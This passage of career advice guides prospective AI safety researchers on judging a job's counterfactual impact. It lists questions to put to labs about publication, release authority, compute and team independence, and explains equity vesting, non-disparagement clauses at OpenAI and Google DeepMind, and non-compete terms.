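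A team's hiring policy can matter more than the quality of the runner-up. If the candidate declines, a manager with approval for one post will probably offer it to the next person on the list. A manager who can hire everyone above a certain standard may hire the runner-up as well, in which case the candidate displaces nobody and adds the full 6 units. Anthropic's alignment science team, which Kidd said was tripling every year, sounds more like the second case. But if it is short of supervisors, each new recruit may displace somebody else. A candidate can ask how long the post has been open, how many people the team intends to hire this year, and what would happen to the budget if they declined the offer.

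The same questions apply to the nonprofit. If the candidate would do work worth 8 units there but a runner-up who is ready to start would do work worth 6, the candidate adds only 2, and the company post that adds 3 is better. METR, by contrast, has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers, so a post there may stay unfilled if a good candidate turns it down.

### Questions to ask the employer

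80,000 Hours points out that people who work at a company tend to believe in it, so even honest employees can give a one-sided account. The same questions are worth putting to a former employee.

- Who uses the team's results? A good answer names a recent finding and the change it led to in a model or a release. The candidate should also ask which capabilities teams use the safety team's tools and tests. If they are the main users, the candidate should assume more leakage.
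- Can the company move staff to other work? 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try for different ones during the hiring process. A whole team can move too. In August 2026, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs department, and critics feared that the team would lose access and independence.
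- What may staff publish, and whom may they talk to? The candidate should ask who approves papers, how long approval takes and when the company last refused it. Written rules on talking to outsiders are especially important, given the dispute over what OpenAI allowed the three researchers it fired to do. The candidate should also ask which of their own ideas they could take with them if they left.
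- Who can delay a release? The candidate should ask for the name of a person or committee, and for the last time they used this power against the company's commercial interests.
- How much computing power will the team have, and who can take it away? OpenAI publicly promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, but reportedly did not provide it.

A company's formal rules on releasing models may contain exceptions. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. In 2025, OpenAI also wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A candidate should therefore ask what the company would do if a rival launched first.

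Spoken assurances are weak evidence of what an employer will do. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), by a former employee, describes senior managers insisting that Google would not sign a particular deal with the Pentagon. Google later signed one that, by the employee's account, did not prevent the use of its AI in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Before starting a job, a candidate should write down any conditions under which they would refuse to work, because it is easier to be honest about them then.

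### Shares, vesting and the freedom to criticise

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Employees usually earn it in stages, a process called vesting, and lose whatever has not vested when they leave. For example, an employee might get $480,000 in shares that vest evenly over four years, with none vesting in the first six months (these figures are also invented). An employee who resigns after five months would get none of the shares, while one who resigns after two years would keep $240,000 worth and lose the rest.

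80,000 Hours says that financial incentives to stay, often called "golden handcuffs", make it hard for some people to leave a company as soon as they think they should. Vested shares can also limit where someone works next, because a government or an independent evaluator may hesitate to hire a person who still has a financial stake in a company they would have to assess.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell without its help, which gives it some power over former staff. Anthropic's stock market listing should make selling easier for its employees. Once they can sell freely, they can reduce their conflict of interest by selling, though they will still lose any unvested shares if they resign.

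A non-disparagement agreement is broader than a confidentiality agreement, because it stops someone from criticising the company even if they reveal no secrets. Before May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their equity if they refused to sign one. Those who signed couldn't acknowledge that the agreement existed, so outsiders could easily have mistaken their silence for approval. OpenAI stopped the practice after a public outcry.

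Google DeepMind's British contracts caused a similar dispute in autumn 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also resigned, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some current staff then found the same clause in their own contracts.

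| Employer | Limits on criticism after leaving | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI before May 2024 | Leavers had to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity | OpenAI has ended the practice |
| Google DeepMind in Britain, existing contracts | Some contracts ban criticism for life | Google told staff it would not enforce the ban against people who leave, but has not changed the contracts |
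| Google, new recruits | None from this clause | Google has removed the part that applied after employment |
| OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 | Standard terms do not appear to be public | Candidates have to ask |

Google's promise not to enforce the clause helps, but Google could withdraw it more easily than it could reverse a change to the contract. British law also offers some protection, because it cancels any term that would stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure". This covers information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and that tends to show a crime, a breach of the law, a danger to health and safety or certain other failures. A researcher with evidence of a specific danger might qualify, but one who only thinks that Google is building AI too quickly might not.

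A contract clause can discourage people even if no court would uphold it. One Google employee suggested that an unenforceable ban would be meant "to basically intimidate people". Kirsch said that staff were scared to speak out about AI safety because of their contracts (quoted in Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*).

Coxon, Benton and Robinson all publicly criticised Anthropic or OpenAI after leaving in 2026, but this doesn't show what their contracts allowed or whether everyone has the same terms. Before accepting an offer, a candidate should ask to see the employment contract, the share agreement and any standard exit agreement, and pay an employment lawyer to read them. The main things to check are whether the company can cancel or restrict the sale of vested shares, and whether any ban on criticism continues after the job ends.

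Some contracts also limit where people can work next. Former Google DeepMind employees said that six-month bans on joining a competitor were common there and that some senior researchers had agreed to a full year, according to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Google keeps paying people during this time, so the financial cost is small, but a year away from the work is a long time for anyone who shares Rodriguez's expectations. A researcher who might later want to join a nonprofit that builds its own AI models, such as LawZero, should ask whether it would count as a competitor.
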